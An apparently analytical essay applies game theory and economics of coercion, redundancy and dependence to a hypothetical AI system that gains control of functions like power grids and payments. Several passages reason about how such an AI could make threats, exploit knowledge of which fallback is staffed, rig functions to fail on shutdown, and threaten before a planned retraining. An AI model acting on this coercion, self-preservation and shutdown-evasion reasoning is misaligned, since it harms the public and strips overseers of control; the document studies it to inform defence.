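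Fallbacks within a function are mostly of this kind, and the order in which people act matters a good deal. A hospital that publicly disbands its crew first can leave the other to bear the cost. In the example, the larger hospital gains by doing this, and the chance that the grid works drops to 75%. Varian finds the same under the sum rule, where acting in turn rather than simultaneously never makes the system more reliable and sometimes makes it less so.

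Varian shows that adding identical users under the sum rule leaves total effort at what a single user would have bought, while the amount that would be best for all of them together keeps rising. Ten hospitals that each value the grid at 4 would still get 75%, though jointly they would want 97.5%. Each hospital sees a crew in place and reasonably declines to pay for another. A firm that plans to switch to a rival AI provider in an emergency is likewise counting on somebody else to pay for the rival's idle capacity.

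Across functions, free riding means matching the weakest protection. If people care only whether society as a whole keeps going, those responsible for payments have no reason to make their fallback better than the grid's, so overall safety depends on the least protected function. Varian adds that where costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because the party with the highest cost sets the level of protection for all. In practice the matching is looser, since banks value working payments for their own sake.

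Brooks criticises the island example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* because nothing stops a cautious landowner from building a dike around his whole property. Suppose two owners each hold half of a square island, with coast equal to two sides of the square. The cautious owner also needs a wall one side long across the middle. His neighbour can use that wall and add two lengths, so together they build five lengths where one dike around the island would need four. Hospital generators are like a private dike. They protect their owner whatever the neighbours do, and they lengthen the time to harm for the whole town, but they may also weaken the common fallback. If generators cut the value of the grid to the larger hospital from 10 to 3, it will stop paying for the crew, and the town will be left with whatever the smaller one buys. Private protection also has limits,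 since a bank, for example, cannot clear payments with itself.

Under the sum rule, Varian would make whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses. Under the minimum rule, that kind of liability does not work in general, and a court or regulator has to set a standard of care that each party must meet. For nested functions, this suggests making one party responsible for the fallback within each function and holding all of these parties to a common minimum standard.

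### Adding an attacker

An adversary makes the weakest-link rule much worse for the defender, because it can look for the weakest point. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) quotes the IRA's statement after its Brighton bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher: "you have to be lucky every time. We only have to be lucky once."

Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the standard result for this contest. A defender with budget X guards *n* targets against an attacker with budget Y. Whoever commits more to a target wins it, and ties go to the defender. The defender must hold every target, while the attacker needs only one. Both sides may choose their allocations at random, and each has to keep within budget only on average. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the defender's probability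 of success is

X / (2*n*Y) if X is less than *n*Y

1 − *n*Y / (2X) otherwise

With ten targets and an attacker's budget of 1, a defender with a budget of 5 succeeds with probability 0.25. The probability rises to 0.5 with a budget of 10, 0.75 with 20 and 0.9 with 50. Doubling the number of targets doubles the budget the defender needs for the same probability of success. With *n* targets, the defender does exactly as well as it would protecting a single target from an attacker with *n* times the budget.

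The defender spreads its money evenly over all the targets, while the attacker spends on at most one. With a budget of 20 and ten targets, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 4 and commits that amount to each target. The attacker does nothing half of the time. Otherwise it picks one target at random and commits an amount between 0 and 4 to it, and half of these attacks beat the defence.

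The attacker concentrates its force on one target because the defence is equally strong everywhere on any given occasion. One unit of force aimed at one target gets through with probability 0.25. If the attacker splits the unit between two targets, both halves meet the same defence, so they succeed or fail together, and the probability falls to 0.125. The defender spreads its budget evenly because any target it guarded less would be the easiest to attack. The attacker picks its target at random, and the defender varies the strength of its defence, because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice.

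A defender with a budget of only 5 leaves all ten targets unguarded half of the time and defends all ten properly the other half. Holding nine of them is worth nothing to it, so it saves its resources for the occasions when it can hold all ten.

*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) models a defender whose resources can each work against several types of attack, and an attacker with a separate budget for each type. If the attacker has a budget of 1 for each of two types, and two specialised teams of defenders have budgets of 3 and 1, the defence succeeds with probability 0.375 by the paper's formula, which is exact for two types. If either team could do the other's work equally well, the probability would be 0.5. Engineers who can restore several functions by hand are therefore more useful than the same number of specialists,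 at least where the specialists are badly distributed.

The attacker concentrates its effort only if the stronger side always wins. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studied a contest with more luck, where a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort there. The attacker then does best to attack every front, because a little effort at a new front raises its chances more than the same effort added to a front it is already contesting, and each front gives it another chance to win. A defender that won each front nine times out of ten would hold ten fronts at once only 35% of the time. Clark and Konrad found that with many fronts the defender's payoff is zero, even where it has an advantage at each of them. They also found that the defender sometimes abandons the defence without any effort, which is a different decision from granting a demand.

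Engineers would need to look for different things under these two versions. If taking over a function is largely a matter of luck, a misaligned system would make many small attempts, and some would probably be discovered early. If superior effort reliably wins, the first visible attempt may be the only one. Experimenters have since tested both versions on people in the laboratory.

When several parties attack together, some free-ride on the others. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between two groups in which only the attackers' best effort and the defenders' worst effort count. In any equilibrium only one attacker is active, and it need not be the one with the most to gain. Several misaligned AI systems with separate aims might likewise each wait for another to take the risk. Copies of one model acting on a single aim would not have this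 problem, which is another reason to count them as one controller.

### What spare providers are worth

So far each target has been a single point of failure. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017 working paper, published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2018) combines such targets with groups that survive if any one member does. A group of this kind corresponds to a function with several adequate providers. The players have no fixed budgets. Each pays for the force it uses and weighs that cost against the value of winning, *v*_D for the defender and *v*_A for the attacker.

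The result depends on a measure of exposure, to which each single point of failure adds 1 and each function with *n* providers adds 1/*n*. The defender's relative strength is *v*_D divided by the product of *v*_A and the exposure. The attacker sometimes stays away if this ratio is above 1, and the defender sometimes leaves everything unguarded if it is below 1.

The three functions of the previous section have five, four and three providers, so their exposure is 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3, or about 0.78. If the defender values success twice as highly as the attacker does, the attacker strikes 39% of the time and wins half of those contests, so the system falls about 20% of the time. Adding the fourth function, which has one provider, raises the exposure to 1.78, and the system then falls about 45% of the time. More than half of all attacks then target that function.

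The benefit of adding a provider depends heavily on which function it serves. Adding a second provider for the fourth function cuts the system's chance of failure from 45% to 32%, whereas adding a sixth for the first function cuts it only to 44%.

Spare providers help the defender. To take a function with four providers, the attacker must strike all four with real force, while the defender guards only one, chosen at random, and the attacker does not know which. In every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one function at a time, and it strikes the functions with the most providers least often. Kovenock and Roberson's 2015 paper extends this to networks in general, where the attacker picks a single minimal cut set at random. The game supports both sides of the dispute about control. The attacker ignores most of the system, as the chokepoint argument implies, but it must take every provider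 of the function it chooses.

This advantage depends on secrecy. If a controller can see which provider has the guard, it needs serious force there and almost none at the other three. To deter it, the defender would have to make taking the function require as many resources as the function is worth, and that total is the same for one provider as for ten. An AI system that reads an operator's email and writes its staff rotas could well know which fallback is staffed. Kovenock and Roberson also mention related work where a defender wants to strengthen its most vulnerable targets without revealing which they are. A well-publicised drill at one control room could similarly reveal which target the defender is protecting.

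In another respect, the game understates the value of spare providers, because an unguarded provider falls to almost any force. In reality, an independent firm running a different model takes some effort to compromise. How much effort depends on how many flaws the providers share.

Other work also finds that redundancy helps the defender, but its details are less secure. Hausken (2008), in *Strategic defense and attack for reliability systems*, concluded that in a chain of functions with parallel providers, adding providers without limit benefits the defender most. However, Kovenock and Roberson, in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, showed that equilibria of the kind Hausken used, in which neither side randomises, do not exist for much of the range he considered. Their own 1/*n* result does not depend on his method, so it still supports having spares.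 Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025), in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, also report that redundancy improves survival. They list cascading failures and the integration of real data among the field's gaps, and both matter here.

### How well the games fit service denial

The assumption that matters most is that one breach loses everything. In Paarporn and Marden's ordinary version of the game, each target has its own value and the defender keeps whatever it holds. In *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023) studied an intermediate case in which links connect the targets and the defender keeps a link only if it holds both ends. For networks whose targets form two groups, with links only between the groups, such as a hub with spokes, the share of links the defender keeps depends on the two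 sides' budgets and not on the number of targets.

| Defender's budget (attacker's is 1) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding all ten targets | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of links kept, both ends needed | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of value kept, targets separate | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |

The same defender appears to have almost no chance in the first row and a good chance in the third. Most services that AI systems provide belong in the lower rows, since a country that loses a tenth of its customer-service lines can still use the rest. The top row applies only to functions that society cannot go without for long, and the games cannot be used to work out how many of these there are.

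The top row also assumes that a breach is final, but security researchers now often model defenders who expect some breaches and plan to recover. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) defines resilience as keeping losses within bounds and restoring performance even against the worst attacker, and *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) includes a maximum recovery time in its game. For service denial, the relevant limit is the time until harm occurs. Suppose people can restore any captured function within that time with probability 0.8. Every breach is then worth a fifth as much to both sides, which leaves their best strategies unchanged. The defender with a budget of 5 still suffers a breach 75% of the time, but severe harm only 15% of the time. It would need a budget of about 33 to do as well by guarding alone. Money spent on quick restoration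 can therefore achieve far more than money spent on protection, if the restoration works.

Functions also differ in how quickly people can restore them, although Paarporn and Marden treat all targets as alike. A controller that knew the differences would prefer to deny the function whose restoration time is longest relative to the time before its loss causes harm. In Kovenock and Roberson's game, functions differ in their number of providers, and the attacker prefers those with the fewest. These may not be the same functions, so a defender who counts only providers could guard the wrong one.

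Paarporn and Marden's players keep to their budgets only on average, so the attacker can save up and strike with more than its usual strength. If both budgets were strict limits, a defender with 10 units could put one on each of ten targets, and an attacker with a single unit could never exceed that on any target. The defender's probability of success would rise from 50% to 100%. The average-budget assumption suits an AI system that can gather strength unnoticed and choose when to strike. That seems plausible for a system that operators trust, and less so for one whose computing they ration and log.

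More basically, every game with an attacker is about seizing something that somebody defends. In the accounts of growing dependence on AI, operators hand over functions because the AI performs them better, so the controller may need no force to acquire them. In that case Varian's hospitals are a closer model than the contest over ten targets, because people rely on a standby crew that each of them would like somebody else to pay for. The contest starts later, when people try to take the functions back.

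The games also do not explain what a captured function is worth. Kovenock and Roberson assign the attacker a value for success, as they must to solve the game. A controller that wants a concession gets only as much as people would give up to have the service back, which depends on how much they would lose without it and how soon they could find a replacement.

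## Economic models of bargaining power and loss

How close a controller comes to extracting everything people would give up for a function depends on who else can supply it and who else wants it. A small example from cooperative game theory, the study of how people divide a gain they can only make together, isolates these two influences.

In the *glove game*, a single glove is worth nothing and a pair is worth 1. Ann holds the only left glove, and Bob and Carol each hold a right glove. Suppose Ann pairs with Bob and takes 0.8 of the gain. Carol, who would otherwise get nothing, can offer Ann 0.9. Bob must then bid higher, and the bidding stops only when Ann has the whole gain. A division is stable, or in the *core*, if no group of players could do better by dealing among themselves. The only division in the core gives Ann 1 and the others nothing.

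If Carol leaves and Dan brings a second left glove, Ann and Dan undercut each other until Bob gets the whole gain. One independent rival has reduced Ann's share from all of the gain to none, which is the broad-control argument in its simplest form. But if Ann and Dan act together, as two copies of one model with one aim would, Bob again faces a single seller.

Ann does so well in the original game only because Bob and Carol bid against each other. If Bob is the only buyer and Ann the only seller, every division of the gain is stable, because neither can achieve anything alone. The same is true if Ann can supply Bob and Carol at once, as a grid scheduler serves every hospital on the grid. A minister bargaining for a whole country is like a sole buyer. She needs the controller, but the game doesn't determine how much she must concede. Even with rival buyers, Ann's share depends on the bargaining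 model. The *Shapley value*, which assigns each player the average of what they add when players arrive in random order, gives Ann two thirds of the gain and each buyer a sixth.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a similar account without the arithmetic in 1962. He argued that my power over you equals your dependence on me, which rises with how much you want what I control and falls with how easily you can get it elsewhere. He thought the weaker side could restore the balance by wanting the thing less, finding other sources, joining forces with others in the same position, or giving the stronger side a larger stake in the relationship. Bob and Carol would be joining forces if they agreed not to outbid each other.

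In 1971 David Hickson and four colleagues applied this idea to departments inside organisations. They argued that a department is powerful if it handles uncertainty for others, is hard to replace, and does central work. Centrality included how quickly and severely a stoppage would affect the organisation's output, which is close to time to harm. They drew on Michel Crozier's study of French tobacco factories, where maintenance workers had unusual power because only they could repair the machines, and kept it by keeping the repair instructions out of circulation. An AI system that runs a function without leaving usable records would also lengthen the time to substitute, whatever its aims.

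### Losing part of a service

A second left glove is a perfect substitute for the first, but most real alternatives are imperfect. A hospital can move to another AI model, but its staff must rewrite their procedures and check the results again. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one product can replace another. If one provider's price rises by 1% relative to another's, purchases from it fall by about σ% relative to purchases from the other.

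In the standard model, σ is constant and above 1, and customers get more out of a fixed budget when they can spread it over more providers. With *n* equal providers, the service that the budget buys is proportional to *n* raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). If a controller withdraws a share *c* of the providers and customers spend as much as before on the others, the fraction of the service left is

(1 − *c*)^(1/(σ − 1))

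| Share withdrawn | Service left, σ = 5 | Service left, σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 41% |
| 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 85% | 62% | 9% |
| 95% | 47% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When σ is 5, withdrawing 95% of the providers removes 53% of the service, and withdrawing the last 5% removes the other 47%. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use the same relation, expressed as a price increase, to measure a dominant state's power over other countries. Their elasticity is 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods. In data for 2019, they found that the United States and its allies often supplied more than 80 or 90% of a country's imported financial services, and that nearly all of China's power came from manufactured goods.

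The same economists write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that a hegemon with 95% of an input can more or less dictate terms, whereas at 85% the target has a usable alternative and the leverage fades quickly. The formula supports the direction of this claim better than its sharpness. On the logarithmic scale they use for losses, going from 85% to 95% control adds as much as going from nothing to 67%, whatever the elasticity, but there is no threshold in between. In financial services, a controller with 85% would already remove 91% of the service, and the remaining providers would be a poor alternative. With an elasticity of 5, even 95% control would leave nearly half of the service. Whether a target can resist depends on whether what remains covers the essential share of its load.

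Clayton and colleagues assume that customers can rearrange all their purchases, and they say their estimates don't cover the very short run. Their formula also assumes that the surviving providers can serve everyone who switches to them at the old price. A minister with a six o'clock deadline can't count on either, so the table probably understates her immediate losses in a function whose providers are already busy.

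The steepness of the curve helps governments that have longer to prepare. In a simplified version of the model where the hegemon supplies 90% of a country's foreign finance and 30% of its foreign goods, moving a dollar away from the hegemon's finance reduces its power about 45 times as much as moving a dollar away from its goods. Clayton and colleagues add that a new provider with a tenth of the market can weaken the dominant one considerably without gaining much leverage itself. They also find that most threats are weak because the hegemon controls too little of the input or the target can easily find a substitute. That matches Ford's experience with its suppliers.

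In Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon may benefit from selling its exports cheaply, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own industries and the hegemon can exploit their dependence later. A cheap and reliable AI service could similarly discourage hospitals and grid operators from keeping fallbacks, even if nobody planned it. Clayton and colleagues also find that a threat to withdraw several inputs together is stronger than a threat to withdraw one, so a controller with one chokepoint would still gain from acquiring more.

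*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how the growth of networks could bring one party's control near 95%. Banks join the messaging system that other banks already use, and the busiest intermediaries learn the most and attract more customers. Firms that want only efficiency end up building hubs, and a challenger must then persuade many users to move at once. Farrell and Newman's *chokepoint effect* is a state's capacity to limit or penalise other parties' use of a hub under its authority. Such a hub may not be a chokepoint in the strict sense, since the excluded party may have slower or more expensive alternatives. Farrell and Newman don't expect this concentration in commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure.

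In Farrell and Newman's account, a position at the hub isn't enough for coercion. The United States could have financial hubs exclude a country if its allies agreed, but it lacked the domestic institutions to require the same on the internet. Similarly, an AI system that only forecasts demand for a grid operator is near a hub but has no power to exclude anyone from it. Farrell and Newman also describe a *panopticon effect*, the ability to gather information from whatever passes through the hub. A controller with that ability could see which customers were preparing to leave and make its demand before they were ready.

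### Small inputs and large losses

The damage also depends on what else needs the missing service. Hulten's theorem gives a first estimate. If an industry can suddenly produce 10% less with the same resources, national output falls by 10% times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, writing in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, point out that the American electricity industry has the same sales share as Walmart, roughly 3%. Hulten's theorem therefore implies, implausibly, that equal productivity losses in the two would reduce national output equally.

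The rule is accurate only for small changes. When buyers cannot easily replace an input, they bid up its price as it becomes scarce, and its share of spending rises. Each further unit lost then reduces output more than the one before. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi estimated that such nonlinear effects almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

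Suppose that natural gas accounts for 1% of an economy's costs. Here σ measures how easily other inputs can take the place of gas, and it is well below 1. If the economy loses a share *c* of its gas and keeps everything else, output as a fraction of normal is

[0.01 × (1 − *c*)^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ − 1))

| Gas lost | Output lost, Hulten's rule | Output lost, σ = 0.05 | Output lost, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
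| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 36% | 50% |

Even a very small ability to substitute for gas makes a 20% loss of it bearable, cutting the damage from 20% of output to 2.7%. It helps much less with a 50% loss. How well people adapt to modest shortages may therefore be a very poor guide to the effects of losing a function completely.

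### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's gas crisis in 2022 tested these ideas. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reviews the debate that followed over the effects of a complete cutoff. In March 2022, Moll, Schularick and other economists used a model by Baqaee and Farhi to forecast a first-year output loss of 1 to 3%. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12%. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the use of such models irresponsible.

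Russia cut the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped it at the end of August. German output still grew by almost 2% that year, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20%, but the losses did not spread, and industrial output as a whole declined only slightly.

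Moll and Schularick were judging their own forecast, so their assessment should be read with some care. As they acknowledge, actual growth does not directly test a forecast of the difference a cutoff makes. The high estimates still look untenable, because growth was near zero in 2022 and 2023, and a 12% loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%. But the growth figures cannot show whether the loss was 1% or 3%.

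A mild winter doesn't explain the result either, since another study that Moll and colleagues cite put gas use in the second half of 2022 at 23% below normal after adjusting for temperature. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecast had held up and credited good policy. He noted that forecasts of this kind assume that prices and incentives keep working, and that governments have often interfered with them.

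Germany lost more than half of its usual gas supply but had to cut consumption by only a fifth, because other countries sold it gas, some of it shipped as liquid through Dutch terminals. If no other supplier had stepped in, the formula with σ at 0.05 would put the loss above 40% of output. The outcome therefore supports the view that coercion needs broad control, because independent suppliers filled most of the gap and users adapted to the rest.

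Germany's gas cutoff is weaker evidence against a real chokepoint, because Germany had time to respond. Gas can be stored, the cutoff came in stages, and the main cut came in summer. Moll and colleagues calculate that even a complete stop at the end of March would have left storage about 25% full after the winter, compared with the actual 65%, so the time to harm would have been many months. Their calculation assumes the same consumption and other imports, so it doesn't test whether people would have coped as calmly.

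Russia had also begun withholding gas before most people noticed. During 2021 it sent Europe almost 20% less through its pipelines than usual, and its gas company Gazprom kept Germany's largest storage site nearly empty. Gas prices rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour to nearly €150 in December, while commentators offered technical and commercial explanations. Because of these early cuts, the main cutoff could harm Germany sooner.

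Fear of the cutoff influenced German policy more clearly than the cutoff itself did. The government kept buying Russian gas, and many observers thought it softened its support for Ukraine and its position on sanctions partly to avoid retaliation. Moll and colleagues conclude that German leaders probably overestimated their dependence. Russia cut off Poland and Bulgaria in the spring after they refused to pay in roubles, and it cut off Germany in the summer even though Germany had kept buying.

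### When compliance pays

A minister who expected a 12% loss would make the same concession even if the actual loss were 2%. A model of losses therefore does not predict behaviour by itself. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the use of a network position against others by the bargaining advantage it yields, but the target can still refuse. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) makes a related criticism of Farrell and Newman's theory, which explains why a state at a hub has leverage but leaves out the domestic politics that shape the target's response.

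Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to work out the logic of threats, observed in the 1960s that a threat needs a promise attached. The target has to judge how far to trust that promise. Let *L* be the loss from refusing, *D* the cost of meeting the demand, and *a* the chance that compliance keeps the service running. Refusal costs *L*. Compliance costs *D* for certain, and with probability 1 − *a* the target suffers *L* as well. Compliance is cheaper only if *D* + (1 − *a*)*L* is less than *L*, which simplifies to

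*D* < *aL*

Clayton and colleagues' model contains the special case where *a* is 1. There, the cost of complying cannot exceed the cost of losing access.

The condition assumes that the controller will certainly carry out its threat. If the probability is only *p*, refusal has an expected loss of *pL*, and compliance is better only if *D* is less than (*p* + *a* − 1)*L*. Suppose a blackout would cause a loss of 100, and the minister thinks the controller has a 0.7 chance of carrying out its threat and a 0.9 chance of keeping its promise if she complies. She should then accept any demand for which *D* is less than 60. If she thinks both probabilities are 0.5, the threshold is 0 and she should concede nothing, however large the loss from a blackout would be.

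Small demands pass this test easily. If refusing would certainly bring a blackout that costs 100, a demand that costs 1 is worth meeting even if the controller has only a 5% chance of keeping its word. Such a demand may still be worth a great deal to the controller. In a separate paper about whom hegemons target, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that a hegemon can gain by exploiting the gap between what an action costs a single firm and what it is worth to the hegemon, because the firm weighs only its own losses. Clayton and colleagues' study of earnings calls suggests that this works, since Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. A controller might ask a hundred hospitals separately for access to their computers, and each might sensibly agree.

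For a sweeping demand, *D* includes everything the controller could do with the concession. Copying a model's weights to a server abroad causes the developers almost no immediate loss, but the copy may cause harm for years. If the controller demands another function, handing it over makes the next threat worse. A minister who counts these consequences may find that *D* exceeds *L*. Compliance would then not be worthwhile even if the controller's promise were perfectly reliable. Much of the outcome therefore depends on whether the person deciding counts them under the pressure of a six o'clock deadline.

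### Repeated demands

A controller that keeps control of the function after its first demand can make another. Suppose that meeting each demand costs the target 20 and refusing costs it 100, whenever it refuses. If the controller always keeps its word, the target should comply if it expects four demands, which cost 80 in total, but refuse at once if it expects six, which cost 120. If there is instead a 10% chance that the service stops anyway each time the target complies, the expected cost is about 81 for three demands and 103 for four, so the target should refuse if it expects four. However, each demand looks worth meeting on its own, so a government that decides afresh each month could lose far more than the blackout would have cost.

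The series ends shortly before a substitute is ready. If society can go without the function for two weeks, people can refuse and wait once the substitute is two weeks away.

A controller that wanted more than one concession would have reason to hold back. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon can gain by committing itself to limited demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. In their basic model, countries that expect unrestrained coercion cut themselves off from the hegemon completely. Clayton and colleagues interpret international institutions partly as a way for powerful states to make such restraint credible. An AI system that has just threatened a blackout has no obvious equivalent to these institutions, and people would have good reason to distrust its assurances. This gives it a further reason to seek a single lasting concession.

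### What the threat costs the controller

Carrying out a threat can hurt the party that makes it. Schelling noted that a failed threat harms the threatener, who must then either carry it out or lose credibility. A controller that shuts down a grid may cut the power to the computers it runs on. If the controller wants to keep running, people have reason to think it is bluffing, and *p* falls.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by withdrawing from trade. The paper simulates a break in each of the 3,160 trading relationships among eighty economies. In the median relationship, one side lost more than four times as large a share of its economy as the other. The larger economy usually lost the smaller share, but what a country buys can outweigh size. Korea's economy is a third larger than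 Australia's, yet if the two stopped trading, Korea would lose about 1.2% of its economic activity and Australia about 0.8%, because Korea's factories need the fuel and ores it buys from Australia.

In 32 of 36 sanctions cases since 1998, the side that started had less to lose. The four exceptions all followed a territorial or other political shock, so having more to lose makes a threat less likely but doesn't rule it out. In six of nine retaliations, the retaliating side had more to lose. These counts are evidence about who uses economic pressure, but not about who gives in, and they omit threats that succeeded without being carried out.

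*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) adds that a country has more power over another when its own production is spread over many supply chains and the target's depends on the one it can disrupt. By that reasoning, a controller with copies in several countries, or in a data centre with its own generators, could threaten a national grid while losing little itself. An AI system might also lose less in a blackout than people do, since its operators can restart stored software, while hospital patients may die. A payments failure differs from a blackout because computers keep running for a while when banks cannot settle their accounts.

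A controller can reduce its own losses by making smaller threats. Schelling described how a threatener may break a large threat into a series of small ones, or create a risk of disaster that it does not fully control. An hour's blackout in one district would hurt the controller very little and would show that it can do more, but engineers would learn where to look for the cause. A state that controls one of Farrell and Newman's hubs can also limit its losses by excluding one party while everyone else carries on. This is easier with payment systems than with power grids, where a failure to balance supply and demand can spread to every customer.

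The people a controller threatens may also be able to shut it down. If they can do that and restore the function within the time to harm, *L* is small and only trivial demands succeed. If the function stops along with the controller, shutting it down causes the same loss as refusing but also ends the series of demands, which makes shutdown more attractive when people expect many more. A controller that anticipates this could arrange for the function to fail whenever anyone interferes with it, and operators who never test a shutdown would have no way of knowing that it had done so.

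The prospect of being shut down also affects whether a threat is worth making. Let *G* be what the controller gains if people concede, *K* what it loses if they refuse and shut it down, and *q* the chance that they concede. The threat is worth making only if *qG* exceeds (1 − *q*)*K*, so *q* must be above *K*/(*G* + *K*). A controller that would lose nine times what it stands to gain needs to be more than 90% sure of success. But the minister's AI system has little left to lose, because a planned retraining would change its aims anyway. If *K* is only a quarter of *G*, the threat is worth making when the chance of success is more than 20%. Operators should therefore have the manual crew rested and on shift before they tell anyone, including the system, that a retraining is coming.

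## Experiments with people and with AI models

The rules for when to comply, and when to shut a controller down, assume that people weigh losses and odds correctly. Economists and sociologists have tested parts of that assumption by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the games, and since 2023 researchers have had language models play some of them too. Most of the volunteers were students playing for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence of the direction in which a rule changes people's choices than of what a minister facing an imminent blackout would do.

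### Paying for a fallback

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, asked people to contribute to a shared good under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules that Varian compared. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When players contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When players submitted sealed bids simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the outcome that theory treats as ideal.

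Fallbacks within a function mostly follow the best-shot rule, and their operators act in turn. The experiment therefore suggests that free riding is worst among the spare providers that the broad-control argument relies on.

The weakest-link rule has a different problem, which is that large groups can fail to coordinate on high effort. The best-known demonstration is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In each round, students chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, and nobody could gain by slacking while the others worked. Even so, in groups of 14 to 16 the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Pairs who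 kept the same partner mostly reached 7.

Much of the difference arises because the chance that everyone chooses 7 falls as the group grows. Choosing 1 pays 70 cents for certain. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same, but only 10 cents if anyone chooses 1. If people choose only 1 or 7, then 7 pays more on average when the chance that everyone else picks it is above one half. Suppose a student thinks each other player is 95% likely to choose 7, independently of the rest. With one partner that chance is 95%, but with fifteen other players it is only 46%, so choosing 1 pays more on average.

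The people who maintain the fallbacks for different functions are in a roughly similar position. None wants to be the weak link, but each may spend less on their own fallback for fear that someone else's will fail, and that fear grows with the number of functions. The students could not talk beforehand, whereas regulators can publish a standard and inspect against it, which removes most of the guesswork about what others will do. Economists disagree about how typical the students' result is. Some read the early experiments as showing that coordination failure is common, while others reviewed the same literature and concluded that it is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

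### Four boxes to defend

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, studied contests between an attacker and a defender in the laboratory. In the experiment, 96 undergraduates at Purdue University competed in pairs over four targets, which the instructions called boxes. A defender who held all four boxes won 200 tokens. An attacker who took at least one won 40 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others. Neither player got back what they spent. Opponents changed every round, and players switched roles halfway through each 20-round treatment.

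Under one rule, the side that put more tokens on a box always won it, while under the other, luck also played a part, as in Clark and Konrad's contest. The table shows what the students did, with the theoretical predictions in brackets. The predictions in the last row follow from each side's theoretical strategy.

| | Stronger side wins, prize 40 | Stronger side wins, prize 80 | Luck matters, prize 40 | Luck matters, prize 80 |
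|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker struck one box or none | 89% (100%) | 81% (100%) | 54% (0%) | 51% (0%) |
| Defender guarded all four boxes | 87% (100%) | 62% (63%) | 92% (100%) | 84% (83%) |
| Attacker won | 33% (40%) | 68% (69%) | 51% (52%) | 68% (74%) |

Defenders behaved much as the theory predicts, usually guarding all four boxes or none. When the stronger side always won and the attacker's prize was 80, they left all four empty in 30% of rounds, compared with a predicted 37.5%. Attackers concentrated on one box under both rules, although under the luck rule they should have attacked all four. Kovenock and colleagues suspect that people find it natural to aim at one target when one success is enough.

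Concentrating on one box probably reduced the attackers' earnings, though how much is unclear. Under the luck rule, with a prize of 40 tokens and wild overspenders excluded, an attacker could expect to earn 3.8 tokens a round by striking one box and 6.7 by striking all four. With everybody included, the figures were 2.8 and 3.1, and when the prize was 80, concentrating earned very slightly more. An AI system able to work out the better strategy would have no reason to copy the students, so engineers who learned from this experiment to expect a single concentrated attack could be unprepared for many small ones.

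Both sides spent more than theory recommends, by 21 to 47% under the luck rule and by roughly 10 to 22% under the other rule. Other contest experiments have also found overspending, so real defenders may invest more than the game models predict. But the stakes were low, since students earned $25 on average and $20 of that was a fee for taking part. No box had a spare, so the experiment did not test whether attackers take redundancy into account. It also did not test the decision to comply, because defenders could not buy the attacker off.

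### One other partner

Bargaining experiments come closer to that decision. In 1978 the sociologist Karen Cook and Richard Emerson, whose account of dependence underlies much of this work, had people trade in small networks where some positions offered better alternatives than others. Players in the favoured positions earned more, even though they did not know their positions were favoured. Once players knew what everyone was earning, concern for fairness restrained the favoured ones.

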